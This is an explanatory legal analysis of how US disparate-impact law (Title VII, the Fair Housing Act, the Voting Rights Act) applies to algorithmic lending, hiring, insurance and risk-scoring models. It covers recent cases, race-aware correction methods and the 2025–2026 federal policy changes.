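The Supreme Court added safeguards for defendants in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas group complained that the state housing agency had approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Justice Kennedy, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that the Fair Housing Act covers unintended effects, but he wanted lower courts to guard against unjustified claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court rules in favor of HUD in disparate impact rule case* (2023) lists causation first among these safeguards.

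A claim based on a statistical disparity fails if the plaintiff cannot identify a policy that causes it. Kennedy called this a "robust causality requirement" and said it protects defendants from liability "for racial disparities they did not create". He worried that defendants would otherwise adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued, which could be unconstitutional. He also wanted judges to resolve weak cases quickly and let defendants explain the valid interests behind their policies. The Dallas group won the argument about the statute but lost its case in 2016, when a trial judge found that it had not linked the disparity to a specific policy.

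For an algorithm, causation can be easy to prove. Kim and Eisler suggest running the model on a set of applicants and comparing the results by race, which works even if nobody understands how the model reaches them. In the mortgage example, the expert can also show that the combination of renting and car loans accounts for 9 points of the 16-point gap, because the gap falls to 7 points when the model can't combine them.

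The lender might reply that it did not "create" the disparity, because Black applicants had less savings on average before they applied and the model only detected the difference. Some courts have accepted similar arguments. When the same Dallas group sued landlords who refused tenants with federal rent vouchers, the Fifth Circuit ruled against it in 2019, partly because the landlords' policy had not caused Black residents to make up most of the area's voucher holders. The Fourth Circuit was more generous to plaintiffs in 2018, when it allowed Latino families to challenge a Virginia mobile-home park that required every adult to prove legal residence, although the park had not caused anyone's immigration status.

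The Fourth Circuit's approach is easier to reconcile with *Griggs*. Duke Power did not create North Carolina's segregated schools, but its diploma requirement was still unlawful because it turned an existing disadvantage into a barrier to better jobs. If liability also required the defendant to have created the underlying difference, hardly anyone could challenge a credit model, since such models work by detecting existing differences.

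### Accuracy as a defence

An applicant who proves causation may still lose at the second step, business necessity. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, makes the best-known version of this argument. A company chooses an outcome it has a legitimate reason to predict, such as default or job performance, and trains a model to find whatever predicts it. The traditional test for business necessity is whether a practice serves a legitimate purpose, and a model that predicts the outcome accurately seems to pass almost by definition. The company can therefore justify its model even if the disparity comes from proxies or from past discrimination in the data.

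A lender that fits its model to repayment records already has the kind of evidence that Duke Power lacked. Prince and Schwarcz agree that firms will usually have little trouble with this defence.

One reply is to challenge what the model predicts. The hospital software described earlier predicted future costs accurately, but a hospital that wants to help its sickest patients needs to know about their health, so that accuracy would be a weak defense if a patient sued. Barocas and Selbst accept that a court should first ask whether the target is legitimate. Challenging the target won't help much against a mortgage lender, though, because a lender needs to predict default.

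The data may be a better place to look, since a model can accurately predict what misleading records show. Suppose 5 per cent of insurance claims are fraudulent among both Black and white customers. The insurer investigates a random 60 per cent of Black customers' claims but only 30 per cent of white customers' claims, and catches every fraud it investigates. Its records will show fraud in 3 per cent of Black customers' claims and 1.5 per cent of white customers' claims. A model trained on these records will treat Black customers as twice as risky and send more of their claims to the investigators, who will then find more fraud among them. Testing the model against the insurer's records would make it look accurate, because the records contain the same error.

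Credit records have a similar gap, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. A model may look accurate for past borrowers but be badly wrong about the kind of people the lender has always refused. A court should therefore ask which people the accuracy test covered before accepting it as proof of necessity.

Another reply, from Kim and Eisler, is that a company has to explain why it needs these particular features and weights, and will struggle to do so if it cannot interpret its own model. This seems too optimistic. Employers have long defended tests by showing that scores correlate with later job performance, a method the Supreme Court discussed in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), and such a study doesn't have to explain why the scores predict performance. A lender could offer the same kind of evidence for a neural network.

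Insurers have tried to avoid the second step altogether. In 2013 the federal housing department refused to exempt risk-based decisions from its rules on discriminatory effects, and a trade association sued. Pallmeyer (2024), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, denied the association's request for judgment in its favour. Under the department's approach, an insurer that prices or screens by risk can argue that it needs to, but must make that argument case by case.

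### Looking for a fairer model

The third step matters most when a model is accurate, because the lender may not need that model if another would work as well. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues, including Barocas, argue that there are usually many similarly accurate models for a task, which can differ in their effects on protected groups. They want companies to have a duty to make a reasonable search for the less discriminatory ones.

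In the mortgage example, the lender's model approves 1,120 people. The expert's model approves 1,170 at the same default rate, including 70 more Black applicants and 20 fewer white applicants than the lender's. The lender would find it hard to argue that it needs its own model, unless switching is very expensive.

A small loss of accuracy makes the case harder. If 5 per cent of the first model's borrowers default and 5.3 per cent of the second model's do, defaults rise from 56 to 62 and repaid loans rise by 44. The second model is still more profitable unless one default costs the lender as much as it earns on about seven repaid loans.

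Title VII doesn't specify how closely an alternative must match the effectiveness of the employer's existing practice. It defines an alternative by the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. That decision required an alternative to be equally effective, taking cost into account. Congress rejected *Wards Cove* as the standard but didn't supply its own definition, so both sides can find support in the older cases.

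For a plaintiff to win by pointing to an alternative, the statute also requires that the employer refused to adopt it. An employer could argue that it did not refuse a fairer model if nobody offered it one before the trial. If courts accepted this argument, companies would have a reason not to look for fairer models, much as a rule based on purpose gives them a reason to avoid audits. A court could limit this problem at the second step by doubting that a disparity is necessary when the company never looked for a way to reduce it. That would bring the law closer to the duty that Black and colleagues propose, although the statute would still require the plaintiff to prove an alternative.

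Proving that the alternative works equally well is also harder than the example suggests. The expert's model approves at least 70 people whom the lender turned down, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid this lender. The expert might use credit records to check whether they repaid other lenders, but some will have got no loan at all.

Chien and colleagues examined 15 lawsuits and regulatory actions over algorithms and listed gaps that researchers could help to fill. The first on their list was finding an equally accurate but less discriminatory model. At least six of the 15 cases had ended in settlements by May 2025. Settlements can compensate people and change a company's behaviour, but designers can't learn from them how a court would weigh accuracy against a smaller disparity.

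### Huskey v. State Farm

Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Illinois, sued the insurer State Farm in December 2022 over its handling of claims. Riian Wynn, another Black homeowner in the state, joined the suit in March 2023. According to their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), a storm tore the roof covering off Wynn's townhouse and three attached ones in March 2022. Wynn and a white neighbour, both insured with State Farm, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. Wynn's claim took about three months longer to resolve and involved at least 50 interactions with employees, and State Farm covered less of the damage.

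The plaintiffs also had a YouGov survey of 648 white and 151 Black State Farm customers in six Midwestern states. State Farm had paid 39 per cent of the white customers and 30 per cent of the Black customers within a month. It had asked 46 per cent of the white customers and 64 per cent of the Black customers for extra paperwork. In their complaint, the plaintiffs blamed software that separates simple claims from complicated or possibly fraudulent ones, and explained that such software can combine inputs that correlate with race.

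State Farm (2023) objected that the plaintiffs had not identified any algorithm or explained how it was biased, and so had not met the causation requirement of *Inclusive Communities*. The judge, Kendall (2023), disagreed in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*. Kendall reasoned that State Farm's decision to automate claims processing with algorithmic tools was a specific enough policy at this early stage, and that the plaintiffs' account of bias in anti-fraud software made the link to the disparities plausible. State Farm had also criticised the survey for possibly leaving out other explanations, such as differences between the claims. Kendall left that dispute for later, but it could be a serious problem at trial.

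Only one of three claims under the Fair Housing Act survived. It alleges discrimination in services connected with housing, which Kendall held could include the handling of insurance claims. The claim that State Farm made the plaintiffs' homes "unavailable" failed because neither plaintiff had adequately alleged that the company's discrimination forced her out. The claim under the section on home loans failed because an appeals court had already held that insurance, which customers buy, is not "financial assistance".

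The surviving claim has moved slowly. In a February 2024 order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a judge noted that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether any of the tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The judge told the parties to identify the tools first and leave the data on claims for a second phase. In January 2025 another judge mostly refused the plaintiffs' request to compel more disclosure (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). The parties were still exchanging evidence in February 2026, more than three years after the suit began.

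Kim and Eisler think so few claims against algorithms succeed mainly because applicants lack information, rather than because of the legal test. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own results. Kim and Eisler want companies to report outcomes by protected class, and regulators to have access to the totals. They also want to let testers submit fictitious applications, as civil rights groups have long done with landlords.

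Reporting would probably help more than testing. Traditional testing compares two applicants who are alike except for race. A model that never receives race, or anything that reveals it, will give both the same score. To expose a proxy, the paired applicants would also have to differ in other variables as real applicants do, which would require good data on those differences.

### Harper v. Sirius XM

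Arshon Harper, a Black job applicant, sued the broadcaster Sirius XM in Michigan in August 2025 over its use of hiring software from iCIMS. Harper says he applied for about 150 jobs and that Sirius XM rejected him for all but one, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Bias* (2025). He claims both intentional and unintentional discrimination under Title VII. Harper also sued under Section 1981, which requires intent, according to Swisher.

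The complaint alleges that the software used colleges, employment history and ZIP codes, which correlate with race. It also alleges that the software carried past bias forward by relying on historical hiring data, as Fisher Phillips' *Another Employer Faces AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* reports. If Harper can prove this, he could answer a defence that the model is accurate, because it would be accurate only at reproducing biased decisions. But his own rejections, however numerous, don't show how white applicants fared. For the claim based on effect, he will need figures on other applicants, which Sirius XM or its supplier probably holds.

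In January 2026, Sirius XM asked the court to rule in its favour on the pleadings alone. The two sides finished their written arguments on 12 March, according to PacerMonitor, and Metz Lewis' *The Monday Coffee Brief* (2026) reported that the case was still pending in mid-August.

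## Can a designer correct a disparity without discriminating on purpose?

In the mortgage example, the plaintiffs' expert produced the fairer model. A cautious lender would look for such a model before anyone sued. But its modellers can't measure the racial gap without knowing applicants' race, and they can't try to close it without letting race influence their choices. If the lender adopts the expert's model to approve more Black applicants, a white applicant who is denied a mortgage as a result can argue that race was the cause, and the lender's files will probably record the motive.

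In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), an employment case, the Supreme Court held unanimously that plaintiffs from majority groups, including white plaintiffs, have the same burden of proof under Title VII as everyone else.

### New Haven's discarded exams

The leading case on this problem is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. City rules required each promotion to go to one of the three highest remaining scorers, so only the top ten were eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies, and all ten were white. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the seven captain vacancies.

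The city discarded the test results because it feared that Black and Hispanic candidates would sue over the disparate impact. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued the city. One of them, Frank Ricci, is dyslexic and had paid someone to read the textbooks onto tape so that he could study for the test.

The firefighters won by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment, even if the city meant well. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The pass rates were far outside the four-fifths guideline, but Kennedy did not think that was enough. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid exam with a smaller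 disparity, and it did not have strong evidence of either. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have let an employer act if it had good cause to doubt that its test would survive a lawsuit.

The city, which had been sued for discarding the exam results, then used them and was sued again, this time by Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter. Briscoe had the highest score on the oral part of the lieutenant exam but ranked 24th overall because the written part counted for 60 per cent. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that *Ricci* did not bar his claim.

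Kennedy's opinion leaves more room for designers than its result suggests. He wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. He objected to changing the outcome after candidates had studied for a test with known rules. A lender is designing a test when it compares several models before releasing one. If it instead scores its applicants, dislikes the racial breakdown and scores them again, it is doing much what New Haven did. Replacing a model for future applicants falls between the two, but it seems closer to designing the next exam, since those applicants have not yet earned a result under the old model.

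### Measuring the gap

The safest use of race is to measure a disparity. A lender can keep race in a separate file, run the finished model and compare approval rates across racial groups without changing any applicant's score. Pauline Kim, a legal scholar, points out in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that public and private organisations routinely collect demographic data without legal trouble.

The data can be hard to get, though. Federal rules require mortgage lenders to record applicants' race but have long barred most other lenders from asking for it. Someone auditing car loans therefore usually has to estimate race by deliberately using surnames and addresses as proxies.

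Measuring a disparity can also lead to a correction that doesn't use race. Researchers needed patients' race to discover the bias in the hospital software, but the manufacturer could then reduce it by changing the target. Kim argues that redefining the problem in this way, or filling gaps in the data, is not disparate treatment. This seems right for the hospital software, since a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients has a reason to prefer the new target whatever its racial effect.

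### Choosing among equally accurate models

Suppose a modeller trains twenty models, finds that five of them predict default equally well, and picks the one with the smallest racial gap. The modeller considered race when choosing the model, but the model itself uses no race data, so two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history get the same score.

A white applicant who would have got a loan under one of the other four models might still call this intentional discrimination. Under *Feeney*, the question is whether the lender chose the model because of its adverse effect on white applicants or in spite of it. A lender that wants to approve more Black borrowers can say it accepted the loss to some white ones. That answer is more convincing for loans than for jobs or school places, because the expert's mortgage model approves 50 more people in total, whereas a school with 100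 places can raise one group's share only by lowering another's. The Supreme Court's decision in the Montgomery County schools case may affect how risky such a choice is for a public body.

The lender has another argument under the logic of *Ricci*. To win a disparate-impact case at the third step, plaintiffs need an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. Once the lender has found one, it has much better evidence than New Haven had that keeping the old model could make it liable. The argument is weaker if the fairer model is less accurate, because the lender has then given up accuracy to change a racial outcome.

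### Fitting with race and predicting without it

The first two methods leave the chosen model's weights as they were after training. A more ambitious method uses race to correct the weights for the omitted-variable bias described earlier. If a regression leaves out race, variables correlated with race absorb part of its effect.

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, propose two versions for courts, which use risk scores to decide whom to release before trial. They surveyed eight tools used in policing, pretrial release, sentencing and parole. All eight excluded race but used criminal history, which correlates with race. Six also excluded education, employment or both. A tool that excluded everything correlated with race would have almost nothing left to predict with.

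They illustrate their proposals with 100 imaginary defendants, 50 Black and 50 white. Forty of the Black defendants and 15 of the white ones have a criminal record. The court wants to predict who will fail to appear for a hearing. In a regression without race, having a record raises a defendant's predicted risk by 71 percentage points. When race is included, a record raises it by 54 points and being Black raises it by 33. The other 17 points in the first regression came from the correlation between having a record and being Black.

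Yang and Dobbie call their first version the "colorblinding-inputs" algorithm:

1. Fit a regression to past cases, using race along with every other input.
2. Keep all the weights, but when scoring a new defendant, replace the defendant's race with the average value. Here that is 0.5, because half of the defendants are Black.

Everyone now gets half of the 33 points. With the regression's starting value of 4 points added, the predicted risk is 20 per cent for a defendant without a record and 74 per cent for a defendant with one, whatever their race.

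The second version is the "minorities-as-whites" algorithm:

1. Fit the regression only to white defendants' past cases.
2. Use the resulting weights to score everyone.

In the example, 10 of the 15 white defendants with a record fail to appear, and none of the 35 without one do. The model therefore gives anyone with a record a risk of 67 per cent and anyone without one a risk of zero. Race can't distort these weights, because everyone in the training data is white.

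The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in appearances that each set of predictions explains. The last two figures in that column are calculated from the numbers in the example.

| Method | Average predicted risk, white (%) | Average predicted risk, Black (%) | Gap (points) | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race used throughout | 20 | 80 | 60 | 58 |
| Race left out | 32 | 67 | 35 | 49 |
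| Colorblinding inputs | 37 | 64 | 27 | 47 |
| Minorities as whites | 20 | 53 | 33 | 42 |

Both proposals reduce the gap compared with leaving race out, but lose some accuracy. Some gap remains because more Black defendants have records, and a record predicts absence even among people of the same race. Police bias may explain some of those records, and neither algorithm corrects for that.

With only one input, the correction changes the scores but not the order, since everyone with a record still ranks above everyone without one. It can change the order in a model with several inputs. If a record counts for 54 points instead of 71, some defendants with a record will fall below others who have none but score badly on another input.

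Yang and Dobbie tested both of their algorithms on data from New York City's pretrial system. Nearly all the commonly used algorithms they examined had substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants. Both of their own would have detained substantially fewer Black defendants than those did. As with credit records, such tests are limited because a court learns whether defendants return only if it releases them.

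At least one public body had already tried something similar. Yang and Dobbie quote a 2016 report in which Pennsylvania's sentencing commission said it had controlled for race when estimating the effects of other factors, then left race out of its proposed risk scale.

Yang and Dobbie argue that their algorithms respect equal protection because two defendants who differ only in race get the same score. This is a good argument for the colorblinding version. A court that objects to that version would have to explain why a model whose weights contain a hidden racial component is more neutral than one with that component removed. But race still enters the calculation, and some scholars think that is enough to make the algorithm unlawful. Yang and Dobbie quote Barocas and Selbst's view that even considering class membership as a possible proxy is "a legal classificatory harm in itself".

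The minorities-as-whites version is more open to legal challenge because it excludes every Black defendant's history from the training data on the basis of race. A judge might see that as a racial classification even though it helps Black defendants in this case. It would also be a strange choice for a group whose members are less risky than white defendants with the same record, because it would overstate their risk.

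### When the trait changes what a feature means

In the example, a criminal record raises the rate of failing to appear by different amounts for white and Black defendants, but the regression assumes the same increase for both. Among white defendants, the rate rises from zero without a record to 67 per cent with one, an increase of 67 points. Among Black defendants, it rises from 50 per cent (5 of 10) to 87.5 per cent (35 of 40), an increase of 37.5 points. The regression combines these into a single estimate of 54 points.

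A designer can capture this difference by adding the product of record and race to the regression. In rounded percentage points, it becomes

risk = 67·(record) + 50·(Black) − 29·(record × Black).

If the designer tries to neutralise race by replacing only the second term with its average, 25 points for everyone, the last term still depends on each defendant's race. A white defendant with a record would get 25 + 67 = 92 per cent, and a Black defendant with a record would get 29 points less, or 63 per cent. The designer has treated two people with the same record differently because of race, and has also ranked their risks in the wrong order, since the true rates are 67 per cent for the white defendant and 87.5 per cent for the Black defendant.

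To remove race completely, the designer has to replace it with the average in the product too. The formula then becomes 25 + 52·(record), which gives everyone with a record a predicted risk of 77 per cent. This treats people equally, but the 77 per cent figure is about 10 points too high for white defendants and 10 points too low for Black defendants.

The designer of a regression can see which terms contain race, but a neural network or a large collection of decision trees may combine race with many other inputs, leaving no separate racial weight to neutralise. One solution is to score each person twice, once as if they were white and once as if they were Black, and average the two results. People whose inputs differ only in race then get the same score, even if nobody knows how the model combines race with the other inputs.

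Averaging over race can still leave proxies in the model. Some methods, such as ridge regression, spread weight over inputs that carry the same information, so a combination such as renting and car loans could still carry part of the effect of race. Averaging would then remove only the share of the effect that the model had assigned to race itself.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

The most direct correction is to keep the scores and change the cut-off. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 620, which is 64 per cent of white applicants and 48 per cent of Black applicants. If it lowers the cut-off to 590 for Black applicants only, it might approve 64 per cent of each group. It would then approve a Black applicant who scores 600 but reject a white applicant with the same score.

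Using a separate cut-off for each group can sometimes make decisions more accurate, for example when a low credit score indicates less risk in one group than in another. But it is the clearest case of disparate treatment among these methods, because the lender would have decided differently if the same person had been of another race. In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

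Courts have been more flexible about sex. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. Jay Bauer, who managed 29, sued, and a trial court ruled in his favour. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court set that ruling aside, holding that different standards can be lawful if they reflect physical differences and are equally demanding for men and women. A lender could hardly make a similar argument about race and credit scores.

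The 1991 ban also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests on the same grounds. A rejected candidate might argue that the colorblinding algorithm does this. The employer could reply that there were no results to alter until it had chosen the weights.

### Is race-aware design discrimination at all?

Scholars who want to protect these corrections disagree about how to defend them. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent treats them as affirmative action and argues that the law leaves room for it. The Supreme Court had allowed some voluntary affirmative action programmes. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), it let an employer reserve half the places in a training scheme for Black workers because the scheme was temporary, addressed an obvious imbalance in jobs long closed to them, and did not unduly harm white workers.

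Kim thinks Bent concedes too much by defending a correction as affirmative action, because that defense accepts that the correction discriminates against white people and needs a special justification. The burden of providing that justification is heavy and may discourage developers from looking for bias. Kim would first ask whether the designer has discriminated at all. Courts have allowed employers to recruit more widely to attract a more diverse pool of applicants, without treating this as discrimination.

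Kim's main argument is that a white applicant who complains about a corrected model has no fixed baseline for the complaint. The applicant has to compare the model with another one under which they would have done better, but equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. If no model is uniquely correct, nobody is entitled to the result that a particular one would have given. Kim accepts that some corrections are probably illegal and that the legality of others, especially those that use race when scoring people, is unclear.

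The opposing view is that a change made to alter racial outcomes is disparate treatment, whatever form it takes. *Ricci* supports this view. New Haven treated all the candidates alike by discarding everybody's results, and the Court still found discrimination because the city's reason was racial. On this view, a modeller who picks one of five equally accurate models for its racial effect has also acted because of race, even though the model itself doesn't use race.

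Kim's argument about the baseline answers part of this well. New Haven's firefighters already had a ranking, while an applicant to a lender that is still choosing its model has nothing comparable to lose. But the lender's motive still matters. If it chose among equally accurate models in order to approve fewer Black applicants, nobody would excuse the choice because those applicants had no right to a particular model. Kim therefore also needs her distinction between removing an unfair obstacle and preferring a group. That distinction is easiest to defend when a designer can point to an error, such as the inflated weight on a criminal record, and hardest when the only complaint about a model is the size of the disparity.

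Bent's approach has become harder to rely on since 2023, when the Court struck down race-based university admissions. Kim's 2022 article also predates that ruling, but its argument depends less on the Court's tolerance of affirmative action. A designer who wants to limit the risk should probably compare models before release, keep race out of the scoring, and record what was wrong with the rejected model besides its racial effect.

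### The "suppression of accuracy" proposal

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, proposed a different objection to such corrections. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could be deceiving its users if it steers an AI system towards goals they don't expect and doesn't tell them. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the statement (FTC (2026)). The agency's announcement cites Colorado's AI law as one that appears to force companies to alter their systems' output.

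According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, a developer that fears liability for disparate impact under state law might change its model's output on jobs, housing or loans. The FTC could treat the change as deception if the output departs from what users expect and the company hasn't adequately disclosed it. Wanting to comply with state law would be no defence, and federal law might override a state law that required the change. Disclosure could protect the company, but a sentence "buried in terms of service" might not be enough.

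Choosing among equally accurate models should be fairly safe under this theory, since it doesn't make the predictions worse. The colorblinding algorithm is riskier because it gives up some accuracy. But leaving race out also reduces accuracy. In Yang and Dobbie's example, that alone lowers the variation explained from 58 to 49 per cent. Lenders leave race out because the law forbids them to use it, and the FTC presumably doesn't regard this as deception, because users expect a lender's model to obey the law.

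The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, makes a similar point about anti-discrimination laws in general, arguing that the FTC has no evidence that reasonable consumers expect AI systems to break them. It also disputes that such laws make AI less truthful, since models trained on biased or unrepresentative data are often already inaccurate. It further argues that rejecting someone for a job or a flat is conduct, which the law can regulate, rather than speech.

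The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They object that it cites no case of a consumer being deceived because a company tried to comply with a civil rights law or state AI rule. They also warn that, under the proposal, fixing a tenant-screening system that accepts white applicants and rejects similar Black ones could count as deceptive. This warning is a fair criticism of the proposal's breadth, although a company that announced the fix clearly enough could probably avoid a charge of deception.

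Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) advises companies to consider whether their disclosures explain when a system puts other objectives ahead of accuracy. But a lender that follows this advice and discloses that it adjusts its model to narrow racial gaps gives rejected white applicants evidence of a racial purpose.

The FTC took comments until 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed the policy statement as a proposal, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would have limited force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) points out that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues. The FTC would still have to persuade a court that a particular company had deceived someone.

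## Can US law still impose liability for effects alone?

Employers and lenders correct disparities partly to avoid lawsuits over them. New Haven discarded its exam results for that reason, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city under Title VII without deciding whether the Constitution lets Congress create this pressure to correct disparities. Critics of disparate-impact liability say the Constitution does not, and in 2025 and 2026 the federal government adopted much of their position. As of early December 2026, people can still sue employers and mortgage lenders over unintended effects, but federal agencies have largely stopped bringing such claims.

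### Scalia's objection

Justice Scalia joined the majority in the New Haven case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), but wrote separately that the Court had merely postponed "the evil day" when it would have to decide whether disparate-impact liability is compatible with equal protection. The Constitution forbids the federal government to discriminate by race, he reasoned, so it must also forbid the government to make others do so. He argued that Title VII puts a "racial thumb on the scales" because employers have to examine the racial results of their policies and make decisions because of those results.

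That last claim is the disputed one. Title VII doesn't order anyone to hire by race, and an employer can keep a test with a racial gap if the test is related to the job. Scalia's point is that the law can still give employers a financial incentive to hire by race. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit over its hiring model, and that the lawsuit would cost $2 million to fight. It could remove the risk by quietly adjusting the model to recommend more Black applicants, at a cost of $50,000 in weaker hires. The expected cost of the lawsuit is $200,000, so the adjustment saves money.

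But the adjustment is illegal, and white applicants can sue over it, as New Haven's firefighters did. If they are also 10 per cent likely to bring a $2 million lawsuit, adjusting costs $250,000 on average and the employer does better to leave the model alone. The pressure towards racial balancing is real, but it depends on employers expecting lawsuits over the model's effects more than lawsuits over the adjustment.

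The pressure would matter less if few practices had uneven effects, but Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group. She has promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who can name a qualification that mattered in a real case and had no such impact. She had not had to pay when she wrote the article. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* quotes the article with approval.

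Heriot is probably right about how common disparities are, and an auditor has many chances to find one in a model. Even if a model treats every group alike, an auditor who makes twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. An employer can still defend the practice as a business necessity. The FTC replies that this defence often provides little protection. That may be true of an informal rule that nobody has tested, but it is less convincing for predictive models because, as Barocas and Selbst argued, an accurate model can satisfy the defence almost by definition.

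The FTC also argues that a finding of discrimination brands someone a racist, and that nobody should face that accusation without clear evidence of motive. Congress has already partly addressed this concern. Under the 1991 law, a victim of intentional discrimination can claim compensatory and punitive damages, but a plaintiff who proves only a disparate impact cannot. That plaintiff can mainly expect to recover lost pay and get an order to change the practice. The law therefore treats an employer with a badly designed model less harshly than one that discriminates intentionally, although the public may not distinguish between them.

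Another complaint is that investigators estimate race from surnames and addresses, a method the FTC calls "dodgy" because of its high error rates for minorities. Random errors would partly hide discrimination. If a lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants, and a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. But the errors are unlikely to be random. The method may count a white applicant in a mainly Black area as Black, and if white people in such areas are poorer than other white people, this can exaggerate the gap. The risk of error is a good reason to check the estimates, but it doesn't apply to mortgages, where lenders record race, and it doesn't affect whether effects should matter.

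### The executive order and the Title VI rule

On 23 April 2025 President Trump made Scalia's objection federal policy. Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", states that disparate-impact liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and "engage in racial balancing". The order commits the government to eliminating such liability as far as possible and directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation that includes it. It did not change Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, because a president cannot repeal a statute by order.

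Regulations are easier to change than statutes. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the parts of its Title VI regulations that prohibited unintended discriminatory effects. Private parties could not enforce those regulations after *Sandoval*, so the rescission mainly removed the department's own power to act, for example against a police force that receives a federal grant and uses a model with unjustified racial effects. The Office of Legal Counsel points out that Congress never wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VI, as it did into Title VII in 1991. The rescission is therefore easier to defend than the Office's later attempt to narrow Title VII.

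### Louisiana v. Callais

The strongest support for that attempt comes from a voting case, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Louisiana has six congressional districts, and about a third of its people are Black. After the 2020 census, the legislature drew a map with one mainly Black district. In 2022 a federal judge found that the map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act because it lacked a second such district. The state then drew a map with two, and other plaintiffs challenged it as an unconstitutional use of race. The Supreme Court agreed with them, 6–3, on 29 April 2026.

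Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits any voting rule that "results in" a denial or abridgement of the right to vote because of race. A violation occurs if members of a racial group have "less opportunity" than other voters to elect representatives of their choice. Congress adopted this wording in 1982, two years after the Supreme Court required proof of intent in *Mobile v. Bolden*. For about four decades, courts understood section 2 to cover maps that weakened minority votes, whatever the legislature had intended.

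Justice Alito, writing for the majority, kept the statute but reinterpreted "less opportunity". He compared a map to the output of an algorithm whose parameters are set by the state. These might include equal populations, compact districts, safe seats for incumbents and an advantage for one party. Under this reading, section 2 entitles a minority voter to the chance of electing their candidate that results from those permitted aims, "nothing less and nothing more".

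Alito also relied on the limits of Congress's power. Section 2 enforces the Fifteenth Amendment, which prohibits only intentional racial discrimination in voting. In his view, a law against "mere disparate impact" would enforce a right the Amendment does not contain. The majority therefore held that section 2 imposes liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

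This differs slightly from requiring proof of intent, and the majority expressly states that a court need not find that anyone intended to discriminate. Alito gives the example of a state whose districting algorithm produces many maps with majority-minority districts. If the state rejects all of those maps and eliminates every such district without a legitimate reason, a court can hold it liable without trying to establish what the legislature as a body was thinking.

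In most cases, though, a state will have a reason to offer. The plaintiffs must then draw an alternative map, without using race, that achieves all the state's legitimate aims, including its partisan ones, at least as well as the state's map does. They must also show that Black and white voters differ in ways that party loyalty does not explain.

Justice Kagan, dissenting with Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought this would amount to an intent test in practice. In her example, a round county in the middle of a state is 90 per cent Black and mostly Democratic, and forms its own congressional district. The legislature cuts the county into six slices and attaches each one to a mainly white, Republican district. If the legislature says it wanted six Republican seats, the plaintiffs lose, because they cannot draw a map that keeps the county together and still produces six Republican seats.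 They lose even though the county's Black voters can no longer elect a representative.

The majority denied that it was requiring proof of intent. Kagan replied that she would welcome the denial if lower courts took it seriously, but she doubted they would. In her example, the legislature's explanation defeats the claim even if the plaintiffs are right about every effect of the map.

### From voting to employment

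On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel applied the same approach to Title VII. The chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, had asked whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The Office concluded that they were not.

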